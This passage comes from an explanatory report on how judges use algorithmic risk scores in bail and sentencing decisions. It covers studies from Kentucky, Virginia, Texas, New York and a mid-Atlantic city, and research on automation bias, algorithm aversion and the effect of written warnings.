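Albright estimates an increase of 30–40% for these borderline cases. A simpler check gave a similar result. Judges learn almost nothing new from the words "low risk" when a person faces only a misdemeanor charge and has no risk factors, but lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

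### Protection from blame

The recommendation changed many decisions even though judges already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can tell when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with someone else, in this case the state legislature.

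In Albright's model, a judge choosing between lenient bail and money bail compares the expected downside of each. For lenient bail, this is the chance that the person fails, multiplied by the blame the judge would get. For money bail, it is the chance that the person stays in jail, multiplied by how bad the judge considers that.

Suppose a judge predicts that a defendant has a 20% chance of failing, and rates the harm of being blamed for it at 10. The expected harm of lenient bail is then 2. With money bail, the defendant has a 60% chance of staying in jail, which the judge rates as a harm of 2.5, so the expected harm is 1.5 and the judge demands money. If a recommendation reduces the harm from blame to 6, the expected harm of lenient bail falls to 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant even though the prediction is still 20%.

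Kentucky's results fit this theory better than the theory that recommendations only convey information. If that were all they did, judges who already knew the risk levels should not have changed their decisions. But the results fit other explanations too. Judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, or followed the advice to avoid having to give a reason for rejecting it. The records don't show what judges were thinking, so Albright's evidence that recommendations matter is stronger than the evidence about why.

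Evidence from Virginia's separate risk tool for sex offenders offers some support for the blame theory. The tool could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet after the state adopted it, people convicted of rape became about five percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by roughly 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score could help them defend a lenient decision. The researchers called this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. They acknowledge that judges might instead have concluded from the tool that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, although it didn't give reoffending rates.

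For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures. A score can lend legitimacy to a difficult decision, but its errors can make the judge's decisions look less legitimate.

The wish to avoid blame can also push judges towards jail. If a tool recommends money bail and the judge releases the person anyway, a later crime looks worse for the judge than it would have without the tool. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

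A recommendation protects the judge whether it is right or wrong, so that protection would tend to make judges follow both good and bad advice more often.

### Who benefited in Kentucky, and for how long

According to slides by Albright, judges rejected recommendations for lenient bail more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes this difference as arising particularly among moderate-risk defendants. Judges tended to treat "moderate" as reassuring when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was black.

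Stevenson and Doleac note that racial disparities grew in Kentucky after the reform largely because some areas followed the recommendations more than others. If the judges who follow a tool's lenient advice work mostly in whiter areas, the tool can therefore widen a state's racial gap even when each judge treats black and white defendants alike.

In an earlier study of Kentucky, Stevenson (2018) found that the reforms changed how judges set bail, and that missed court dates and new crimes before trial increased. These increases alone don't show that judges' decisions became less accurate, because releasing more people usually leads to more successful releases as well as more failed ones.

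Criminal Legal News reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by 2016. This may be partly because later laws gave judges more freedom to ignore the recommendations. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so the large effects in that study cover only the first two years.

### Two months in Texas

Travis County, which includes Austin, had no research-based risk score until 14 January 2013. From that day, officers calculated one for more than 75% of people booked into its jail. They used a tool from Ohio that bases the score on a person's age, missed court dates, earlier time in jail, job, housing and drug use. They often also recommended release or detention, and passed the release recommendations to the judge.

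The sudden start let researchers compare people arrested just before and just after it. The county had not publicised the date, and hardly anyone would have timed a crime around it, so the two groups should have been alike. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that judges granted 6.5% more bonds that required no money and that detention before trial fell by 8.5% (both relative changes, not percentage points). An earlier version, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), found that the benefits went mainly to poor defendants.

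Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there was weak evidence that nonviolent crime did. Based on these results, the policy looks like a modest success for people who couldn't afford bail.

However, the increase in no-money bonds and the fall in detention lasted no more than two months. If the researchers had looked only at the first few weeks, they would have reported that risk scores reduce detention, and a county copying the policy would have expected the reduction to last.

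The effects in Virginia lasted longer but also faded. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the tool's first two years. It was smaller a year later, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who got an alternative punishment fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later.

Judges may pay more attention to a tool when it is new and they have just been trained on it. Or they may try it, decide that it doesn't help and go back to their old habits. Either way, the fading is a problem for Raji and Liu's exposure model, in which judges follow a tool more as they see it in more cases. Courts should also keep checking whether judges use their tools, since a good result in the first year may not last.

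### When judges ignore the tool

Virginia's tool was mandatory, but only about 70% of apparently eligible defendants had a score on record. Some of the others were not in fact eligible. Officials were less likely to calculate a score when the lawyers had already agreed on a specific sentence.

Stevenson and Doleac cite a later survey of Virginia judges in which only half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results. One judge replied "I also don't go to psychics" when asked about the tool.

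Pennsylvania's sentencing tool seems to have had even less influence. Pruss (2023) conducted 23 interviews there and found that judges ignored the tool or did not know about it. Albright cites this work as evidence that courts don't use algorithms the way people expect. Interviews can't show how much the tool changed sentences overall, but making a tool more accurate won't help judges who don't know about it.

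Reviews that combine studies from many places also suggest small effects. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) found that adopting risk tools was associated with somewhat less detention and incarceration, but the result was no longer statistically significant once they removed studies at high risk of bias. Such bias can easily arise when a county introduces a tool alongside other changes meant to reduce its jail population.

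Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review draws on later work by Lawson and colleagues (2024), conclude that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. That is a fair description of the average, but the effects differed greatly between places. Kentucky's 15-point rise in lenient bail, for example, was large, at least while it lasted.

### Why the effects differed

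Kentucky and Virginia differed in what a judge had to do to reject the advice. *Judging Risk* notes that states have made these tools advisory, but some advice is easier to ignore than others. A Kentucky judge who rejected a recommendation had to give a reason, though it could be brief. Virginia judges had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the guidelines. For a low-risk defendant, both the alternative punishment and the ordinary jail or prison sentence counted as following the guidelines, so a judge could disregard the recommendation without giving a written reason.

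This may also explain why official monitoring did not revive use of the Virginia tool. From 2009, the state formally considered judges' compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them. But sending a low-risk person to prison for the usual term counted as compliance, so it did not hurt a judge's record.

Judges' decisions also depend on the consequences for themselves. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A tool that recommends release works against this pressure, so it probably won't have much effect unless it gives the judge real protection. A law that names the people to release may protect a judge better than a score from a court officer. Comparing Kentucky with Travis County can't confirm this, though, because the two also differed in their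 tools, their defendants and how often their judges were already releasing people.

Whether judges need to predict better depends on the goal. A state that only wants fewer people to need money for bail can succeed by persuading judges to be more lenient with nearly everyone, whatever their exact risk. This is roughly what happened in Kentucky, where lenient decisions rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. The PSA had a similar but smaller effect in Utah. Reducing crime without locking up more people is harder, because judges have to change whom they lock up and choose well. Virginia's judges shifted punishment towards higher-risk people, but reoffending did not fall.

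Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores can bring reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for rejecting the recommendations. Such a penalty would probably have brought Virginia closer to its goal of less incarceration. It would also have discouraged judges from showing mercy to young people and from rejecting advice they had good reason to think was wrong.

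## When judges overrule the model, are they right?

A judge who overrides a tool may know something important that the tool doesn't record, such as that the defendant has just started drug treatment, or may be reacting to a detail that has little to do with whether the defendant will come back to court. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky often departed from the advice, but counting departures doesn't show which of them were mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list this question among the main gaps in the research.

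Angelova and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to fill this gap in a study of bail judges, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. They found that overrides made decisions less accurate for about 90% of the judges and more accurate for the other 10%.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

Judges in this unnamed mid-Atlantic city have received risk scores since the mid-2000s. The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool recommended detention for anyone with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and some form of release for everyone else.

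Judges also saw facts that the tool ignores, including the defendant's race, the details of the charge, whether the person had a home or a telephone, and any warnings from a pretrial officer. They usually decided from this written report before the hearing, which generally took less than five minutes and almost never involved a prosecutor, so the researchers could see most of what the judges saw.

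Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Many of these overrides might only mean that a judge was more lenient than the tool's designers, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. A judge who ranked defendants by risk the same way as the tool, but used a different cutoff for release, would perform the same as the tool in this comparison.

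They used the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released to estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be arrested again if judges released everyone.

About 90% of judges had a higher failure rate among the people they released than the tool would have had. On average, the judges' rate was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released people at random.

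A judge does worse than random when the people they detain are, on average, safer than the people they release. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released, about 13 people, failed. If 14.7 of every 100 defendants would have failed had all been released, then only about 1.5 of the 17 detained would have, or 9%. But the margin of error on that 9% is about 12 points, so the detained group may have been the riskier one.

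The comparison with random release also depends heavily on the researchers' choices. The share of judges who did worse than random was 84% when the researchers counted only new arrests, but 20% when they counted only missed court dates. The comparison with the tool varied less, with 74% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool across the checks. The study's evidence that most judges did worse than the tool is therefore much stronger than its evidence that most did worse than random release.

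Angelova and colleagues also built a machine learning model like the one in the New York bail study. If judges had followed it exactly, the failure rate would have been about 0.4 points lower than under the city's simple tool. The judges' overrides raised the rate by 2.4 points, so in this city they affected it about six times as much as switching to the more accurate model would have.

### What the better judges did differently

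To find out why some judges did better, the researchers split them into two groups. They called judges high-skill if the estimated chance that they did worse than the tool was below 90%. This definition is loose, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the tool. Even so, the group's failure rate was 1.5 points below the tool's on average, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

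The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the tool uses. If the judges had always decided as this model predicted, both groups would have done slightly worse than the tool, by nearly the same amount. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, and the low-skill judges' were worse. In the New York bail study, judges' departures from their predicted decisions looked like mostly noise. That seems true of most judges in this city too, but not of the best ones.

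The difference therefore probably lies in how judges used facts outside the tool. The table compares people with the same risk score and similar records:

| Fact outside the tool | Change in chance of release, high-skill judges | Change in chance of release, low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Address in another state | −3 points | −9 points |
| No telephone | −6 points | −10 points |
| Violent charge involving an adult | −4 points | −2 points |
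| Officer noted an aggravating factor | About zero | +2 points |

According to the researchers, an out-of-state address or a missing phone number is a weak predictor of risk, while a violent charge or an aggravating factor is a stronger one. Low-skill judges reacted more strongly to the weak predictors and less appropriately to the stronger ones.

Low-skill judges were also about ten percentage points more likely to set money bail for people with the same score. The report did not include what a defendant could afford, so a risky person with savings might go home while a safer person without savings stayed in jail. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

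This makes "skill" harder to interpret. If treatment keeps someone out of trouble, the judge who ordered it will have a lower failure rate without being any better at predicting who would fail. The study's method assumes that each defendant either would or would not fail on release, whatever the conditions, so it can't separate choosing the right people to release from helping them after release.

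The clearest example of a bad reason to detain a defendant is another defendant's arrest. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer unrelated defendants. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows a drop of about 12 points in the second shift. High-skill judges' release rates did not detectably change, but the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

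Judges seem to have reacted to a frightening case without learning from it. Across all judges, most of the extra detentions were of people the tool had recommended releasing, and the failure rate among those still released barely changed. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

In a survey of 28 of the judges about how they set money bail, low-skill judges gave more weight to race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. High-skill judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who were equally likely to fail, so accuracy and fairness did not conflict here. About a third of all judges had smaller gaps than the tool.

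### What happens when judges comply more often

If most overrides are mistakes, decisions should improve when judges override less. Elections offer one test. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual behavior, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little.

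The timing fits Albright's theory that judges use recommendations to protect themselves from blame. Esthappan likewise found in interviews that judges selectively cited risk scores to justify harsher decisions.

But the election results don't show that the advice was bad. An appendix by Angelova and colleagues covers 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection in 2017. The tool recommended detention in 20% of the cases. If judges detained ten more of every 100 people in that group, they would detain another 2% of all defendants. In the study of 62 judges, 29% of the people the tool recommended detaining failed when released, so the overall failure rate would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. The election analysis could easily miss a drop that small.

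Following advice to release looks more promising. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who complied most released more than three times as many defendants as those who complied least. Yet defendants assigned to the most compliant judges were no more likely to reoffend, and racial gaps in detention were smaller.

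Anwar and colleagues conclude that the strictest judges could follow the advice more often without making the public less safe. This is plausible, but following release advice is nearly the same as being lenient, since a judge who released everyone would follow all of it without looking at the scores. The result is therefore better evidence that strict judges detain too many people than that judges should trust the tool's assessment of who is risky.

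When New York City judges disagree with the current tool, they are usually stricter. The tool scores people from 0 to 25, and a higher score means a person is more likely to come to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's advice with judges' decisions at 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of people.

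| Charge | Judge agreed with advice to release without conditions | Judge agreed with advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 83% | 75% |

These rates show how often judges agreed with the advice, not how often they followed it, because they include cases in which the judge would have made the same decision without it. Goh and colleagues also can't tell whether the judges looked at the advice.

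They argue that judges gave too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the tool already takes into account. The tool predicts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.796. Of the people charged with a violent felony whom the tool recommended for release and who got out before trial, 92% attended every court date.

That figure leaves out the people who stayed in jail, so it can't prove that the judges were wrong about them. But even if they had been released and had missed court twice as often as the people who got out, 84% would still have attended every date. New York law requires judges to set only the conditions needed to make sure people return to court. But it also lists other factors they must consider, so some overrides may reflect the law rather than a bad prediction.

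Who benefits from the advice also varies widely by borough and race, which the citywide averages don't show. For nonviolent felonies, judges agreed with 72% of release recommendations in the Bronx but only about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. For violent felonies, they agreed with 43% of release recommendations for white people, 32% for Hispanic people and 26% for Black people, although the tool recommended release at nearly the same rate for all three groups. Differences in charges, records and other documented facts explain about half of the 17-point gap between Black and white defendants.

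### Why the Dane County judge did better than the tool

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have restricted many more people unnecessarily than the judge did. This is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' finding that a tool alone would have beaten most judges.

One reason is that the studies gave the tools different cut-offs. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA at the county's own cut-off, which was stricter than the judge. Angelova and colleagues moved the cut-off to match each judge. The same tool can lose the first kind of comparison and win the second, as in this invented example with 1,000 defendants, 200 of whom would fail if released:

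| Who decides | People restricted | Released and failed | Restricted but would have complied | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 130 | 180 | 310 |
| Tool at the county's cut-off | 360 | 100 | 260 | 360 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 250 | 120 | 170 | 290 |

At the county's cut-off, the tool makes 50 more errors than the judge. If it restricts only as many people as the judge does, it makes 20 fewer. The ranking of defendants is the same in both rows, so the extra errors come from the cut-off local officials chose. Nobody has published this comparison for Dane County, so it isn't clear how much of the judge's advantage there would remain if the tool restricted only as many people as the judge.

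The tools were different too. The mid-Atlantic city built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. Dane County used the PSA, a national formula, and its scores for the risk of missing court seem to have done poorly there at distinguishing people who missed court from those who appeared.

The Dane County judge could also hear from lawyers before deciding, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided before anyone spoke. An override is more likely to be right if the judge has just learned something useful. The Dane County trial also had so few decision-makers that its result may reflect one unusually good judge. A trial in the mid-Atlantic city with a single judge from the top 10% would also have found that the judge beat the tool.

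The two studies also defined release differently. In Dane County, a cash bail order counted as a restriction even if the person paid and went home. In the mid-Atlantic city, anyone who paid counted as released. A judge there who correctly guessed which of two defendants was riskier still did badly on this measure if the judge set bail that the safer one couldn't pay and the riskier one could.

### Can a court tell who will override well?

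Bail judges who overrode the model more often were not clearly better or worse than the others, so the override rate can't be used to identify the good judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode the advice 18% of the time overall, but they rarely overrode advice to release and often overrode advice to detain, and some overrides helped while others did harm. A court that simply capped overrides would therefore restrict its best judges along with the rest. Hiring may be different, since a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which Angelova and colleagues cite, found that managers with higher override rates ended up with worse hires.

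Judges' backgrounds did little to predict their skill either. Experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and time as a prosecutor were not significant predictors. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this difference was no longer significant when the researchers considered all the characteristics together. They tested eight characteristics, so there was roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

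A judge's own track record is more useful. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose failure rate looked one point worse than the tool's in the first half was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second. After they corrected for chance, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.64, so skill seems fairly stable over time.

But a court can't make that correction for a single judge. Without it, earlier performance explained only about 8% of the differences in later results, even though the judges had decided an average of about 600 cases each. After several years, a large court could probably identify a group of judges whose overrides tend to help, but it would misplace some individuals and know nothing about new appointees. A county with one or two commissioners couldn't use the method, because it depends on comparing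 strict judges with lenient ones.

Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which outside facts matter, telling them what happened to people they released, and adding the most useful facts to the tool. They did not test whether any of these would help judges who override the tool poorly learn to do it well.

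## Do people rely on automated advice too much or too little, and do warnings help?

Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better by overriding their tool less often. Critics of courtroom algorithms usually worry instead that judges will defer to a computer without thinking. Psychologists have found evidence of both problems. The same person can rely on advice too much, by following it too often when it is wrong (a high *f2* in the earlier formula), and too little, by rejecting it too often when it is right (a low *f1*).

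### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, or to miss what the system fails to flag. It causes two kinds of error:

- **Commission errors:** acting on wrong advice despite other information that contradicts it. For example, a judge might follow a recommendation of cash bail although the file shows that the missed court date behind it was a clerk's mistake.
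- **Omission errors:** missing a problem because the system gave no warning. A judge might see a low score for someone with no record and overlook the threats described in the police affidavit.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for both errors with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment with the same design and matching figures. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever they passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened about 100 times over eight short flights.

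Half of the students also had a computer aid that signaled when to press a button. It gave no signal for six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers had told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
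| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All events** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

(The 6.0 is worked out from the other figures in its column.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one of them disregarded all six.

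But the aid improved performance overall, because it was usually right. On average, it raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on the others. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. So advice can make people more accurate on average even when it causes automation bias, although a court might care more about the new errors than about the average.

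Professional pilots make these errors too. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

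### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and concluded that attention plays a central role. People doing several tasks at once tend to stop checking whatever the automation usually handles well. They may look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found this problem in experts as well as beginners, and practice did not eliminate it.

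One result from the flight simulator fits this account less well. Students with the aid did not follow the target detectably more closely with the joystick, as they should have if they had moved their attention there from the gauges. The students who made more errors of both kinds tended to say that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map, so they may have made less effort overall. Aviation Today reports that Skitka compared this with the way people work less hard when they share a task with a group.

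Either explanation could apply to a judge who finishes a bail hearing in less than five minutes. But unlike a pilot who can check a warning against a reliable gauge, the judge has nothing in the file that shows for certain whether the defendant will return to court. This makes it harder for the judge to catch wrong advice and for researchers to prove that the judge relied on it too much.

### Algorithm aversion

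People can also be too quick to abandon a tool. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to predict how well business school students had done, based on their applications. Participants had to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some saw how well the model predicted the performance of 15 past students, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both and some saw neither.

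The model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, because they had seen it make mistakes. Their confidence in it fell from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own, larger mistakes did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, and 83% of them saw the model forecast more accurately. They were still among the least likely to choose it. In two of the studies, people forecast each state's rank by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but even this didn't persuade them to choose the model.

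Participants in the experiments had to use either the model's forecasts or their own for all cases, while a judge can follow a tool in one case and override it in the next. Someone who refuses to let a model decide every case may still find its advice useful.

Judges also see a biased sample of a tool's mistakes, because only wrong advice to release someone is discovered. Algorithm aversion could therefore make judges trust advice to release people less, without reducing their trust in advice to detain them. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, because their participants saw the right answer every time.

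### Selective adherence

Some people follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested this in the Netherlands by asking participants to make a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites their work as evidence on public administration.

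People were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later study with civil servants did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, and the scandal may have made officials more careful.

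If judges behave like the first group, an average follow rate will hide the problem. Suppose judges follow advice to detain in 40% of disagreements about minority defendants and 20% of those about everyone else. The tool could be equally accurate for both groups and still lead to more needless detention of minority defendants. Albright found a similar racial gap in how Kentucky judges responded to advice to be lenient.

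### Experiments on bail and sentencing

Green and Chen gave 554 online workers descriptions of real defendants whom judges had released. Each worker read about 25 defendants and forecast each one's chance of missing court or being arrested again. Half of the workers also saw forecasts from a machine learning tool with an AUC of 0.67, similar to that of the tools courts use.

The researchers scored each forecast as 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting compliance as 0 and failure as 1. For example, a forecast of 30% scores 0.91 if the person complies (1 − 0.3²) and 0.51 if the person fails (1 − 0.7²). A forecast counted as a false positive if it was above 50% and the person complied.

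| | People without advice | People with advice | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The advice closed nearly 60% of the gap in average score between people and the tool. Participants would have done better still by copying the tool, so on average they relied on it too little. They had little reason to disagree with it, because the descriptions they read contained only the five facts that the tool used, plus race and gender. A judge who has also heard from a defence lawyer has more reason to disagree.

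Participants also couldn't tell how accurate they or the tool were. The more confident they were, the less accurate their forecasts tended to be, and their ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy in the cases they saw. Twenty-five cases is not many for assessing a tool, but a new judge may not have much more evidence than that.

When the tool's forecast was higher than participants' unaided forecasts, the advice moved participants, on average, 68% of the way towards the tool's forecast for black defendants and 54% of the way for white defendants. When the tool's forecast was lower, the advice moved them about 60% of the way for both groups.

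People who saw the advice also forecast a higher risk than the tool did 30% of the time for black defendants and 22% of the time for white defendants. Green and Chen found that this was linked to facts such as prior arrests and convictions, with no significant link to race after accounting for these facts. The tool had already counted the defendants' records, so participants were counting them twice. Goh and colleagues suspected New York judges of the same mistake.

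*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), another experiment with laypeople, found a smaller effect. Participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing a machine's advice, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. That percentage includes cases in which the participant already agreed with the machine, so it is not the rate at which participants followed advice they disagreed with. If they had disagreed in 28% of cases, for example, 7% would mean that they switched in a quarter of those cases. The PSA had an effect of similar size in Dane County.

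Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges to sentence an invented defendant, and varied whether he was relatively poor or well off and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Without the assessment, about 46% of judges chose incarceration for the poorer defendant and 60% for the richer one. With it, the figures were about 61% and 44%.

Judges who weren't thinking much about risk may have seen poverty as a reason for sympathy, while those who saw the assessment may have seen poverty as a sign that the defendant would reoffend. The assessment moved sentences in opposite directions for the two defendants, which a study of the average sentence would have missed. Because the defendants were invented, the experiment can't show which sentences were better.

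### What the pooled experiments show

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

When people alone did better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI alone did better than people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI. One plausible reason is that people who know a task well can also tell when advice about it is wrong.

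The Dane County judge made fewer errors than the PSA alone would have. Given the pooled results, a court might therefore expect the judge to do even better with the PSA, but the trial found no significant improvement. Few of the pooled experiments resemble a bail hearing, so they are a weak guide to any particular court.

### Do judges rely too much on risk scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on automated advice, and that this should calm fears of automation bias. The trial and court records partly support this view. The Dane County judge seldom switched to the PSA's recommendation, and Virginia judges responded less to their tool over time.

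But a judge who rarely follows advice can still follow it mainly when it is wrong. In the earlier example, the first and third judges each switched to the model's choice in 60 of 300 disagreements, yet the advice helped the first and harmed the third.

Omission errors are even harder to find. In cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond, the Dane County judge ordered cash bail less often when shown the recommendation than when not. Some of these changes may have prevented needless cash bail orders, but in other cases a reassuring score may have led the judge to overlook something worrying in the affidavit. The trial measured the total change in errors, so its results can't separate the two.

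There is better evidence that judges rely too little on automated advice than that they rely too much, at least in the mid-Atlantic city. That doesn't mean judges everywhere should defer more, since always following the PSA in Dane County would have led to more needless cash bail.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are probably right that judges seldom follow risk scores blindly. The evidence that judges choose the right recommendations to reject is weaker, and it comes from bare scores and short recommendations, not from persuasive written arguments.

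### Written warnings

The best-known legal remedy comes from *State v. Loomis*, in which a Wisconsin defendant challenged the use of a COMPAS score at his sentencing. The trial court said it had used the score only to corroborate its findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such a score if it was not the only deciding factor and came with written warnings about its shortcomings, according to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016). The law professor Danielle Citron objected that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect the system is flawed.

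The warnings tell judges, among other things, that the company keeps its formula secret and that the tool may rate minority defendants as riskier than they are. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't help a judge work out which scores are wrong. So a general warning will probably make judges follow both good and bad advice less often.

That can make decisions worse. In the earlier example, a judge who follows 60% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, makes 760 correct decisions out of 1,000. If a warning lowers that share to 40% for both right and wrong advice, the judge makes 740. The same warning would help if the model were wrong in most of its disagreements with the judge.

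Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. The participants, 878 American laypeople with jury experience, considered 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the chance of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

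The experiment shows that a warning can change what people think about a risk without changing what they do. A court that surveyed its judges after introducing warnings might find them more sceptical and wrongly conclude that their decisions had changed too. However, the participants were former jurors, and judges may take an instruction from their own Supreme Court more seriously.

More specific training had some success in the flight simulator. In a second experiment, Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs and gave them one of three kinds of training:

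| Training | Wrong instructions obeyed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, and people tend to make these two errors | 2.59 |

Only the third kind of training significantly reduced commission errors, and students who received it still obeyed about 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the training detectably reduced omission errors. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor working with a partner had a detectable effect on either type of error. Showing judges how people go wrong with risk scores might therefore work better than printing a reminder on every report, but training alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

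### Changing when judges see the advice

A court could instead ask judges to make a provisional decision before they see the tool's output. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this order in two experiments where participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment.

This suggests that deciding first reduces *f2*. It might also reduce *f1*, because people who have committed to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad. A court would need to measure both effects. If most judges already reject too much good advice, as in the mid-Atlantic city, making them decide first could do more harm than good.

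Provisional decisions would also show how often each judge disagreed with the tool and then switched. Researchers now have to estimate this by comparing groups of cases. However, provisional decisions would differ slightly from unaided ones, because a judge who knows that advice is coming may think less carefully.

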